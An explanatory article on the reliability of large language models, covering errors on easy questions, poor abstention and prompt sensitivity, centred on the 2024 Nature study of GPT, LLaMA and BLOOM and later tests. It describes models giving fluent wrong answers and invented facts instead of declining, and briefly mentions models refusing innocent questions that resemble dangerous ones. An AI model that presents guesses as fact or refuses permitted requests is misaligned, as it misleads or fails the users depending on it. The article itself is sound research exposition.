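# Reliability failures of large language models: difficulty mismatch, poor abstention and prompt sensitivity across model families

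## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces text, such as answers, summaries, translations and computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A language model's reliability is how far people can depend on what it produces. Researchers study reliability separately from ability because a very able model can still fail in ways its users don't expect. Three such failures recur in the literature: models make mistakes on questions that look easy, answer when they ought to decline, and change their answers when the wording of a question changes.

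A language model can be far better at a task than earlier models and still be less reliable for its users. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) illustrates this with addition. Early language models failed at sums as small as 20 + 183, so regularly that nobody used them for arithmetic and the errors did little harm. A few generations later, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people had reason to start using them as calculators. Such a model might then get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right. Given a 100-digit sum it couldn't do, it would produce a wrong total instead of declining to answer. The models behind this example date from 2020 to 2023, so it doesn't show how well a 2026 model adds.

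### Models, prompts and families

A prompt is the text that a user submits to a model, which is often part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Most users deal with systems, and a result about a model does not automatically carry over to a system built on it. Zhou and colleagues ran models on their own computers or reached them through programming interfaces rather than a chat product, although the three newest GPT models in their study came with a moderation filter on the output.

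Developers first train a model to predict text, using billions or trillions of examples. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with something other than an answer. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that human judges prefer, or rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues call the base models "raw" and the post-trained ones "shaped-up".

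Some post-training also produces reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues show the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning wrongly answered "sugar cube" and gave a full line-by-line explanation. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning models make such errors less often on problems that benefit from working in steps, but they can also fail by producing irrelevant or repetitive steps. The *Nature* study did not cover reasoning models.

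A model family is a line of models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA or Alibaba's Qwen. Models within a family can differ considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, published with that release, describes the fast model gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to the reasoning model o3. A claim about how "GPT" behaves therefore means little unless it specifies the version.

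The remaining distinction is between proprietary and open-weight models. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through a service that the developer runs or licenses. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers set by training, also called weights) and then run or modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers often release the weights but withhold other components, such as the training data. The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones in capability by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They also have a practical advantage for studying reliability. LLaMA and BLOOM, an open family from the research project BigScience, come in matched pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, so Zhou and colleagues could separate the effects of post-training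 from those of size. The GPT family offered no such neat pairs.

### Three outcomes instead of two

Most tests mark an answer right or wrong, but Zhou and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response gives no answer to the question, for whatever reason. Accuracy is the share of responses that are correct, and prudence is the share that are either correct or avoidant.

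Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A gets 70 right, declines 25 and gets 5 wrong. Model B answers all 100 and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. B is more accurate, but A is more prudent because it avoids a wrong answer on 95 questions, while B does so on 80. When A answers, it is right 93% of the time (70 out of 75), compared with 80% for B.

Whether a user should prefer A or B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Count a right answer as 1, a declined question as 0 and a wrong answer as minus *c*. Then A scores 70 − 5*c* and B scores 80 − 20*c*, so A scores higher when *c* is greater than two thirds. Somebody solving an anagram can check any suggestion at a glance, so a wrong one does almost no harm and B is the better choice. Somebody who asks about the dose of a medicine, or needs a precedent for a legal brief, may not discover an error until it has caused harm. That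 person should choose A and look up the 25 questions it declines elsewhere. Refusals can also be inconvenient. If each declined question counts as minus *d* instead of 0, the threshold for *c* rises to two thirds plus five thirds of *d*, and B may be the better choice for a user in a hurry with no other source at hand.

Prudence is no better than accuracy as a sole measure. A model that declined every question would score 100 for prudence and be useless.

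The gap between the two figures can be much wider for real models than in the invented example. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. (In this field, a "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.) The table lists them alongside models A and B, and each prudence figure is the sum of the first two columns.

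| Model | Correct (accuracy) | Declined | Wrong | Prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 95% |
| B (invented) | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 25% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Under the scoring above, where declined questions earn zero, gpt-5-thinking-mini is preferable once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. It is hard to think of a user for whom the penalty should be lower. The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. However, these are a developer's figures for two models on one deliberately hard test, so they do not establish how either model behaves in everyday use.

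### Not knowing and not being willing

A model may decline to answer for different reasons, which the word "refusal" tends to blur. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes three. The question may be unanswerable, or the information given may be insufficient to answer it. The model's confidence in its response may be too low. Or the request or the response may conflict with human values, as when somebody asks for help with a weapon.

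For reliability, abstention means declining to answer on either of the first two grounds, because no one can know the answer or because this model can't. Safety refusals are different, since the model may have the information and withhold it. The two behaviors can occur independently. A model might refuse every dangerous request and still make up a birthday for anyone it is asked about, and a model with no safety training might consistently decline questions it can't answer.

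The *Nature* study's category of avoidance is broader than abstention. It includes epistemic and ethical refusals, as well as base model continuations that happen not to answer the question. These responses all count equally toward prudence because none gives the user a wrong answer. But a base model that rambles counts as prudent only by accident, so a high avoidance rate is not evidence that a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

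*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back when they should, counts a response as abstention if it says "I don't know", conveys serious uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. It does not count a response that accepts the question as written and answers it without sufficient caveats. Some responses, such as a long answer with one cautious sentence at the end, could be judged either way.

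Safety refusals can affect reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes reliability, the sustained performance of the required service, from safety, the freedom from intolerable harm. Frequent harmless errors make a service unreliable without making it dangerous. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses an innocent question for resembling a dangerous one has failed its user, even though the refusal contains nothing false.

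### Errors that users can anticipate, notice or avoid

Zhou and colleagues define reliability from the user's perspective. Users need errors to follow a pattern they can understand and adapt to. A model is reliable for its users to the extent that they can anticipate its errors, notice them when they happen, or avoid them by rephrasing the question or asking someone else.

Engineers have an older definition, and Zhao argues for applying it to language models: reliability is the probability that a service will do what its users require, without failure, over a stated period or number of tasks and under stated conditions. In the simplest case the chance of failure on the next request is

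P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*),

where P(*x*) is how often a request *x* comes up in a given person's use, and F(*x*) is 1 if the software fails on it and 0 if it does not. For a model whose output varies from one attempt to the next, F(*x*) can be a probability in between. Engineers call the set of frequencies P(*x*) the operational profile. Imagine a model that fails on 10% of sums in words and 1% of sums in symbols. Somebody who writes nine sums in ten in words will see it fail 9.1% of the time, and somebody with the opposite habit only 1.9% of the time. Both are using the same model, and a single test score would describe it to both of them in the same way.

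The formula also implies that collections of strange failures should be read with caution. In a document accompanying the *Nature* study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gathered dozens of examples from models that were newer at the time, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. They call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the faults existed in those models, but not how often users would meet them. Zhao cites an old study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would help users less than removing one that caused a failure every five years.

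Early models that could not add were very unreliable by the engineering definition, but for Zhou and colleagues they were at least predictable. The two definitions mostly agree if users can learn from the errors. People who know that a model cannot add stop giving it sums, so sums drop out of the operational profile, along with the failures they caused. Users can only adjust this way when they can see a pattern in the errors, and the three failures make that pattern harder to see.

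Errors on easy questions, or difficulty mismatch, make a model's mistakes hard to anticipate. People judge what a model can do partly by how hard the task looks to them, so they expect a model that handles 50-digit sums to handle four-digit ones. The problem also occurs in models outside the *Nature* study. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that almost every leading model it tested made genuine mistakes on almost every one of its sets of simple tasks. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems had generally become more reliable, but they still listed counting the objects in an image among the tasks that leading systems get wrong.

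Poor abstention makes errors hard to notice. When a model declines to answer, the user can see that something is missing. But a fluent wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the user has to know the subject or check the answer to tell them apart. A statement of confidence could help if it were calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model was right.

Prompt sensitivity makes it hard for users to avoid errors by finding a wording that works and sticking to it. Replacing a plus sign with "Add" doesn't change a question's meaning, but it may change the model's answer from right to wrong, with no warning to the user. Zhou and colleagues also found that a wording that does well on hard questions can do worse on easy ones, so even users who test wordings carefully may settle on the wrong one.

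Each of these failures would be less harmful without the other two. If models abstained well, it would matter less that they made errors on questions that look easy. If they made errors only on hard questions, users would know which answers to check. When all three failures occur together, the user does not check a wrong answer because the question looks easy, and does not reword the question, which might have exposed the error, because the model gives no sign of doubt.

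*Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, opens with an example in which a leading open-source model was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. A user who asked once would have received a date in the requested format, with nothing to suggest it was a guess. Asking again would have exposed the problem, because the reply varied by chance even though the wording of the question stayed the same. Repeating a question is therefore an easy way to catch some guesses, but consistent answers don't show that a model is right, since it can also give the same wrong date every time.

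## What did the 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM find?

One invented birthday shows that a model can guess, but measuring how common such failures are, and whether newer models have fewer of them, requires testing many models on many questions. Zhou and colleagues attempted this in the *Nature* study. Some people in the field had expected part of the problem to go away with time. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the study, quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on the gap between what people and models find difficult. He said in 2022 that "maybe over time that discrepancy will diminish". The study's models came out between 2020 and 2023 and are now several generations old, so its results are best read as a history of three model families in those years.

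### Models, questions and prompts

Of the 32 models, ten are from the GPT family, ten from LLaMA and twelve from BLOOM. Seventeen are base models and 15 are post-trained. The GPT group has four base models from 2020, the smallest of which is GPT-3 ada, with 350 million parameters. It also has three post-trained versions of the largest GPT-3 model (text-davinci-001, 002 and 003), GPT-3.5-turbo and two builds of GPT-4 from 2023. The LLaMA group has seven base models and three post-trained "chat" versions. The BLOOM group has six base models and six post-trained counterparts named BLOOMz.

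Each model answered questions from five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The last column shows the researchers' estimate of the percentage of ordinary people who would fail each example.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35%) |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe" (18%) |
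| Locality | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | Obscurity of the starting city | Within 27 km of Toronto (92%) |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions | About 1,540 | Human ratings | What light does in a diamond (37%) |
| Transforms | Extract, edit or reformat information | 730 | Amount of text and of editing | Find the domain in an email address (39%) |

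The science set combines 1,000 basic questions from the OpenBookQA benchmark with graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark. The transforms set covers 73 small office-like tasks, with ten examples of each. One task is to shorten every keynote in a conference agenda by 15 minutes and move the later sessions forward. Another is to pull a patient's prescriptions out of a long medical history and list them alphabetically.

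To put such different tasks on one scale, the researchers surveyed people about how hard they expected the questions to be. (A second survey tested whether people notice wrong answers.) They then looked for a simple property of each question that tracked those expectations, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used a logistic curve to convert it into a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates the percentage of people who would fail the question, based on people's own judgments, and Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. The same group later developed scales that rate questions by the abilities they demand.

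The researchers gave every model each question in 15 different English wordings. They wanted requests that a person might naturally type, so they took the wordings from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet, or modeled them on what they found there. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, to zero. Differences between a model's responses to the same question should therefore come almost entirely from the wording.

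This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so the researchers wrote rules for a program that sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Finally, they ranked the questions in each benchmark by difficulty and divided them into 30 equal bins. Each bin holds about 52 anagrams but only about 24 transforms, so the transform results at each difficulty level are based on few distinct questions.

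### The six indicators

Zhou and colleagues measure each model's proportion of successes, prompting stability and difficulty concordance. They calculate each measure twice, once counting only correct responses as successes and once counting all prudent responses. The proportions of successes are the accuracy and prudence figures in the previous section.

Prompting stability is the probability that a response stays in the same category when the wording changes. Write *c*(*j*, *p*) for a correct response to question *j* under prompt *p*. The first half of the calculation is

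*s*(correct) = P( *c*(*j*, *p*′) | *c*(*j*, *p*) ),

the chance that a randomly drawn wording *p*′ works, given that *p* worked. The second half is the chance that a response which is not correct stays that way. The researchers average the two, and because the average always lies between 0.5 and 1, they stretch it to a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model is asked two questions in five wordings each, and gets question A right all five times but question B only once. Five of its six correct responses are to A, where a randomly drawn wording will always give a correct response. The sixth is to B, where the chance is one in five, because the draw may pick the same wording again. The chance that a correct response stays correct is therefore (5 × 1 + 1 × 0.2) / 6, or 0.87. The four responses that are not correct are all to B, and each has a 0.80 chance of staying not correct. The mean of 0.87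 and 0.80 is 0.83, which is two thirds of the way from 0.5 to 1, so the score is 67.

If the model had instead got each question right in three wordings out of five, its accuracy would still be 60%, but the two chances would be 0.6 and 0.4 and the score would be 0. Success with one wording would not help predict which questions would succeed with another. A model that got every question right in 14 of its 15 wordings would also score 0, although its users would seldom see an error. The stability score therefore means little without the accuracy.

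Difficulty concordance describes how closely a model's results resemble a single step, with success on everything up to some level of difficulty and failure on everything beyond it. The measure comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, who call it generality and use it to compare people, animals and machines. They write ψ(*h*) for the share of questions of difficulty *h* that the model gets right, and define

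Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h* and *M* = ∫ *h* · ψ(*h*) d*h*.

The first integral, Ψ, is the area under the curve of success, or the model's capability. The second, *M*, gives successes more weight the harder the questions are. For a perfect step *M* is exactly Ψ²/2, and no other arrangement of the same capability can make it smaller. The spread,

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²),

is thus zero for a perfect step and grows as successes move away from the easy end. Generality is 1/*S*. Zhou and colleagues convert it into a score out of 100 with the formula *x*/(*x* + 1) × 100, which works out as 100/(1 + *S*).

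The next table applies this to four invented models, each with 50% accuracy on questions spread evenly over a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A different scale would change the scores but not their order. The correlation column shows how consistently success falls as difficulty rises across 30 bins, with −1 as the strongest possible value.

| Share correct, from easiest to hardest | Rank correlation with difficulty | Spread | Concordance |
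|---|---|---|---|
| 100% up to the middle, then 0% | −0.87 | 0 | 100 |
| Falls evenly from 100% to 0% | −1 | 0.29 | 78 |
| Falls evenly from 60% to 40% | −1 | 0.47 | 68 |
| 50% throughout | None | 0.50 | 67 |

Correlation only measures the direction of change, so the model that falls from 60% to 40% has a perfect correlation even though it gets four in ten of the easiest questions wrong. The model with the step would be the most useful for deciding what to delegate, but its correlation is weaker because its results do not change within either half. The study could therefore find both that difficulty predicts a model's errors well and that no level of difficulty is safe.

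### What changed between the early and the later models

The study made six findings, two about each of the three failures. On difficulty, people's expectations were a fair guide to which questions would give models more trouble. In every benchmark, models got fewer questions right as the human difficulty score rose, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition.

The models improved mostly on hard questions and continued to make errors on easy ones. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The GPT models made notable errors on easy anagrams, as did the LLaMA models on easy science questions, and both families made errors on easy locality and transforms questions. After the researchers discounted lucky guesses in the science benchmark, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level.

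The share of avoidant responses fell drastically between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers replaced many of them. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed the same trend, but less strongly.

The remaining avoidance was rarely concentrated on harder questions, where it would have been useful. The last three GPT models showed a weak tendency to decline more often as questions got harder on anagrams, locality and science, as did a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. Elsewhere, avoidance stayed flat, or rose at first and then leveled off while errors kept rising. Users therefore couldn't rely on the models to decline even the hardest questions, just as they couldn't rely on them to answer even the easiest ones correctly.

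Prompt wording affected the later models less. The base GPT models were so sensitive to wording that it affected their performance even on simple addition, and they could answer some easy questions only when the prompt was well chosen. The six post-trained GPT models were much less sensitive. LLaMA's chat versions also improved on its base models, but by less. Zhou and colleagues found that even the steadier models' performance still varied with wording on some questions at every level of difficulty.

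Finally, the study found that some prompts produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, which can mislead users who choose a wording by trial and error.

### Separating size from post-training

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in its training data and post-training, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size, so comparing the two can't show which change had which effect. The LLaMA-2 and BLOOM families make it possible to separate the effects of post-training and scale because they include nine matched pairs of base and post-trained models. A difference within a pair points to post-training, while a trend from small to large within either group, base or post-trained, points to scale.

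Zhou and colleagues plotted the results against the computation used to train each model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). They added the other models for which they knew this figure, including the base GPT-3 models. Training computation ranged from 6.41 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-3 ada to 8.10 × 10²³ for the largest LLaMA-2, more than a thousand times as many.

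Post-trained models avoided answering far less often than base models and gave far more wrong answers. Larger models were correct more often, as expected from earlier research, but they were not wrong less often, and among base models the share of wrong answers rose considerably with size. Correct and incorrect answers can both increase when avoidance falls, because the three categories add up to 100%.

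The researchers also calculated wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, *i*/(*a* + *i*), where *i* is the number of incorrect responses and *a* the number of avoidant ones. They call this share ultracrepidarianism, from an old word for people who give opinions on things they know nothing about. It increased strongly with model size, so when a larger model didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than a smaller one to have given a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question.

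This analysis leaves out OpenAI's post-trained models because the company has not published how much computation they took, so it cannot explain why avoidance nearly vanished in GPT-4. "Post-training" also covers different things in the two paired families. BigScience trained BLOOMz on a large mixture of tasks and did no separate safety training, while Meta used human preferences and several kinds of safety training for the LLaMA-2 chat models. The pairs therefore show that post-training as a whole reduced avoidance, but not which part of it did so. The BLOOM pairs are also slightly uneven, because the researchers had to compress BLOOMz to run it on their hardware.

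### Did the models really become less reliable?

The study's title makes a stronger claim than its six indicators support. Compared with base models, the post-trained models did better on three indicators, accuracy and stability under both definitions of success. They did worse on two, prudence and the concordance of correct answers with human difficulty. The sixth, the concordance of prudent responses with human difficulty, hardly differed. Someone who cares most about predictable errors, as Zhou and colleagues do, has reason to give the declines more weight, but that is a value judgment the data don't settle.

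Among the post-trained models alone, the evidence for a decline in reliability is weaker. The most powerful model in each family had the best accuracy and stability. On the other three indicators, it did no better than the family's weaker models and sometimes did worse, but the scores rose and fell without a clear trend. It is fair to say that the models did not become more reliable on those three indicators.

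The fall in prudence needs a closer look because Zhou and colleagues found that the base models' avoidance tended to be accidental, consisting of text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Imagine a base model that gives 10 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 60 pieces of unusable text. After post-training, it gives 50 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, and declines 5 questions. Its prudence has dropped from 70% to 55%, and wrong answers now make up 90% of the responses that are not correct, up from 33%. But the model has mainly learned to answer, and its answers are now right 53% of the time instead of 25%. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the study, described the trade similarly in a remark to *Nature* that Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* repeats: "And that means more correct, but also more incorrect."

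Others can work out how much of the lost prudence this accounts for by counting the graded responses. Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, a copy of the description of the project's code, lists the full set of responses and grades among the files the researchers have released.

Some of the finding would hold however one classifies the output of base models. Unusable text is easy to recognize, so users lose a warning when plausible errors replace it. Avoidance also fell from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, and since both models follow instructions, learning to answer at all can hardly explain that drop. The researchers did see admissions of ignorance replace unusable text in post-trained models, which they count as progress, but the change was inconsistent and too small to offset the general fall in avoidance. The most telling result is that avoidance rose so little with difficulty in models that were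 able to decline.

The decline in concordance has a similar weakness, which comes from the formula. A model that fails at nearly everything has almost no successes to spread out, so it scores high. On the 0-to-1 scale used above, a model that gets 2% of questions right at every level of difficulty scores 88, which is better than one whose success falls evenly from 100% to 0%. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a normalized version of their measure that accounts for such extremes, but the *Nature* study's 0-to-100 conversion fits the plain version. The high score is in a sense deserved, since a model that always fails is easy to predict. But concordance can then fall simply because a model has begun to succeed at something. This probably explains part of the gap between the weak base models and the rest, but it can't explain why GPT-4 gained so little on easy questions over GPT-3.5-turbo.

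The 30 bins rank questions within a benchmark, so the easiest locality questions are not necessarily easy for people. Even the example about Toronto, a well-known city, has an expected failure rate of 92%. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia pointed out a related limitation, that the people surveyed were not experts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted the same general population to rate every benchmark.

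Addition has a different complication. The researchers drew the length of each number at random between 1 and 100 digits, so many of the sums with few carries must pair a very short number with a very long one. Adding 7 to an 80-digit number is easy for a person, since most of the digits stay the same, but few users would have that in mind when they think of a simple sum. Anagrams give the clearest evidence because the easiest bin should consist entirely of three-letter words, which makes the GPT models' failures on easy anagrams hard to explain away.

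The study's results also include an exception to the claim that no safe region exists. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Both the press release and the summary of the findings, which states that the latest models of all three families had no reliable area, omit this result.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, also of the Open University of Catalonia, questioned the choice of tasks. He told Science Media Centre Spain that anagrams, sums and geographical questions are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use the models for them. This objection applies less to the science and transforms benchmarks, where the models also made errors on easy questions and the tasks look more like ordinary use. Still, Zhou and colleagues concede that they had no data on how often people use each kind of prompt, so they could not weight the errors by actual use.

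The most serious limit is the selection of models. The study left out models that use external tools and models that reason at length, and the paper says that these may behave differently. A model that can use a calculator can avoid many of the addition errors. Reasoning models were barely available when the article appeared, about two weeks after OpenAI introduced o1. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, noted in the same set of reactions that *Nature* had received the manuscript in June 2023, more than a year before publication. He thought the conclusions would probably extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built in similar ways, but he expected o1 to be different. When he tried the article's example prompts on o1-preview by hand, it did markedly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

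Zhou and colleagues made their own informal check, a collection of anecdotal examples. In it, o1-preview unscrambles "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but then turns "myyum" into "mummy", which has one *m* too many, instead of "yummy". o1-mini and o1-preview often spent 50 to 140 seconds or more on some of the hardest benchmark questions and then gave a wrong answer without saying that the task was beyond them. Universitat Politècnica de València cites the newer models as evidence that all three problems remain. The two checks are compatible, since a model can fail less often than GPT-4 and still fail in the same ways.

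## Do models still fail on questions that people find easy?

Nobody appears to have rerun the 2024 study on models from 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct count of how many of the errors it found on easy questions remain. The newer evidence comes from other tests, mostly of small models, and the definition of "easy" varies between them.

### Three meanings of difficulty

A question can be difficult because people expect to fail it, because they do fail it, or because models fail it. The 2024 study used a survey to measure people's expectations. Researchers can measure actual failure by giving the questions to people or models and counting the errors. The three measures often differ. For example, many people expect to spell "accommodate" correctly but misspell it, while a spelling checker gets it right every time.

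A count of failures also depends on who took the test. A question that half of all schoolchildren fail may trouble hardly any engineers. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If *a* is 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a test-taker one unit below it has a 27% chance. A computer looks for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. A question comes out as difficult if even the test-takers who did well elsewhere failed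 it.

Item response theory works well for people because the human population changes slowly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that the population of language models changes quickly, so the estimated difficulties can shift whenever researchers add new models. They cite two analyses that used factor analysis, a related method, to look for the abilities underlying models' test scores. One found three abilities, and the other, a few months later, found only one. Most versions of item response theory also can't estimate the difficulty of a question that nobody has attempted, which is the kind users usually ask.

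### Words that people find and models miss

In the Spelling Bee, a daily *New York Times* puzzle, players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Each word must have at least four letters and include one compulsory letter, but players may reuse letters. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is compulsory, "wagon" and "awning" count but "along" does not.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 of these puzzles from June and July 2025. For each answer, they knew what share of 10,000 players had found it, so they could measure human difficulty instead of estimating it. They ran seven models in 39 configurations, which differed in whether the model reasoned before answering and how much text it could produce. Thirty used open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Six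 used Claude Haiku 4.5 and three used GPT-5-mini, both smaller proprietary models from 2025.

The models missed ten words more than 92% of the time, even though over 80% of players found them. The table shows six of these words. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the miss rates and the number of puzzles in which each word appeared.

| Word | Players who found it | Model attempts that missed it | Successful attempts, all models | Attempts by GPT-5-mini |
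|---|---|---|---|---|
| loll | 83% | 98% | 2 of 117 | 9 |
| illicit | 84% | 98% | 2 of 117 | 9 |
| acai | 84% | 97% | 3 of 117 | 9 |
| papa | 89% | 96% | 5 of 117 | 9 |
| data | 91% | 94% | 12 of 195 | 15 |
| toon | 92% | 92% | 12 of 156 | 12 |

The miss rates pool all the configurations, and the Qwen models dominate the pool. GPT-5-mini must have missed "loll" at least seven times out of nine, since all the models together found it only twice. But the table's figure for "toon" is consistent with GPT-5-mini finding it in all 12 attempts. Together, the models also did badly on ordinary words, missing nearly three quarters of the four-letter answers on average. The best Qwen configuration found 23% of all the answers, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini at its highest setting. The human figures may overstate how well people do unaided, because the puzzle's website offers players hints.

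Tuck and Verma suggest that models miss these words because they look unusual and models favor letter patterns that are common in ordinary text, but they haven't tested this hypothesis. All ten words repeat at least one letter, so the models may instead have made too little use of the rule that allows letters to repeat. The settings may also have contributed. Tuck and Verma ran the Qwen models with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse pieces of text that have already appeared, and this could make it less likely to produce a word like "papa".

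No configuration gave a final answer containing a word with a forbidden letter. The letter rule is easier to follow here than in the anagram that o1-preview turned into "mummy", because letters can be repeated and a model only has to track which ones are allowed, not how many of each. Still, the models now had trouble finding valid words rather than following the letter rule.

Across all the words, the models' misses followed human difficulty only loosely. The rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.30 for the four Qwen models of standard design, 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model missed words in exactly the human order of difficulty. Squaring these figures suggests that human difficulty accounts for about 8 to 18% of the variation in the rankings. The largest Qwen model scored 83% higher than the smallest on the study's combined measure of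 finding answers and avoiding invalid ones, yet its misses followed human difficulty hardly more closely.

These correlations are much lower than the ones in the 2024 study, but they don't show that models and people now differ more in what they find difficult. The 2024 study grouped questions into bins, which averages out the quirks of individual questions, while Tuck and Verma compared single words.

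Stronger models had a smaller drop in success from easy words to hard ones. The share of words found fell by a factor of 19 from the easiest quarter to the hardest for the smallest Qwen model, and by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5-mini. Word length also affected models more than people. Human players were 1.3 times as successful with four-letter words as with words of seven letters or more, while the ratio for models ranged from 1.5 to over 71.

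### Programs that are hard to read

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science undergraduates who had predicted the output of short Python or JavaScript functions. Each of the 20 functions had an original version and four obfuscated ones, which were written to be harder to read but did the same thing: one with meaningless variable names, one with misleading names, one with a scrambled order of execution, and one with both meaningless names and scrambled order. The students got 40% of the originals right and 31% of the hardest versions.

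The seven models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. For the four reasoning models, accuracy on each task correlated with the students' accuracy, with coefficients of 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three, two of which specialized in code, the correlations were 0.02 to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

Le and colleagues conclude that reasoning models come closer to human sensitivity to complex code. Their result fits that conclusion but doesn't show that reasoning training is the cause, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in family, age and size. The comparison had no matched pairs like the ones that let the 2024 study isolate the effect of post-training.

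The model with the highest correlation, Phi-4-mini, also got only 3 to 6% of the answers right, at least partly because of the prompts. On the original code, it scored 0% with a bare request and 65% with a prompt that included a worked example and an instruction to work line by line. Its average over all the prompts therefore reflects how it handled the prompts as well as which programs it could follow. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B provides better evidence because it got 64% of the originals right and had a correlation of 0.37. It did better than the students overall, but still had somewhat more trouble with the programs they found hard.

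Misleading names reduced the same DeepSeek model's accuracy from 64% to 52%, but the most experienced students scored higher with them (56%) than with the original names (40%). None of the models improved in the same way. The experienced students may have stopped trusting the names and traced the logic instead, but the group was small, so the size of their improvement is uncertain.

Both experiments suggest that using what people find hard to predict where a model will fail works somewhat better than chance. Neither experiment included the leading models of 2026, so they don't show how large the mismatch is in those models.

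### How ADeLe measures questions and models

In ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how much each question demands of several abilities, rather than giving it a single difficulty rating, and then measure how much of each ability a model has. They released the work as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026. The figures below come from the preprint.

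The first step was to write 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions for every level. A separate score records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing, so a multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%.

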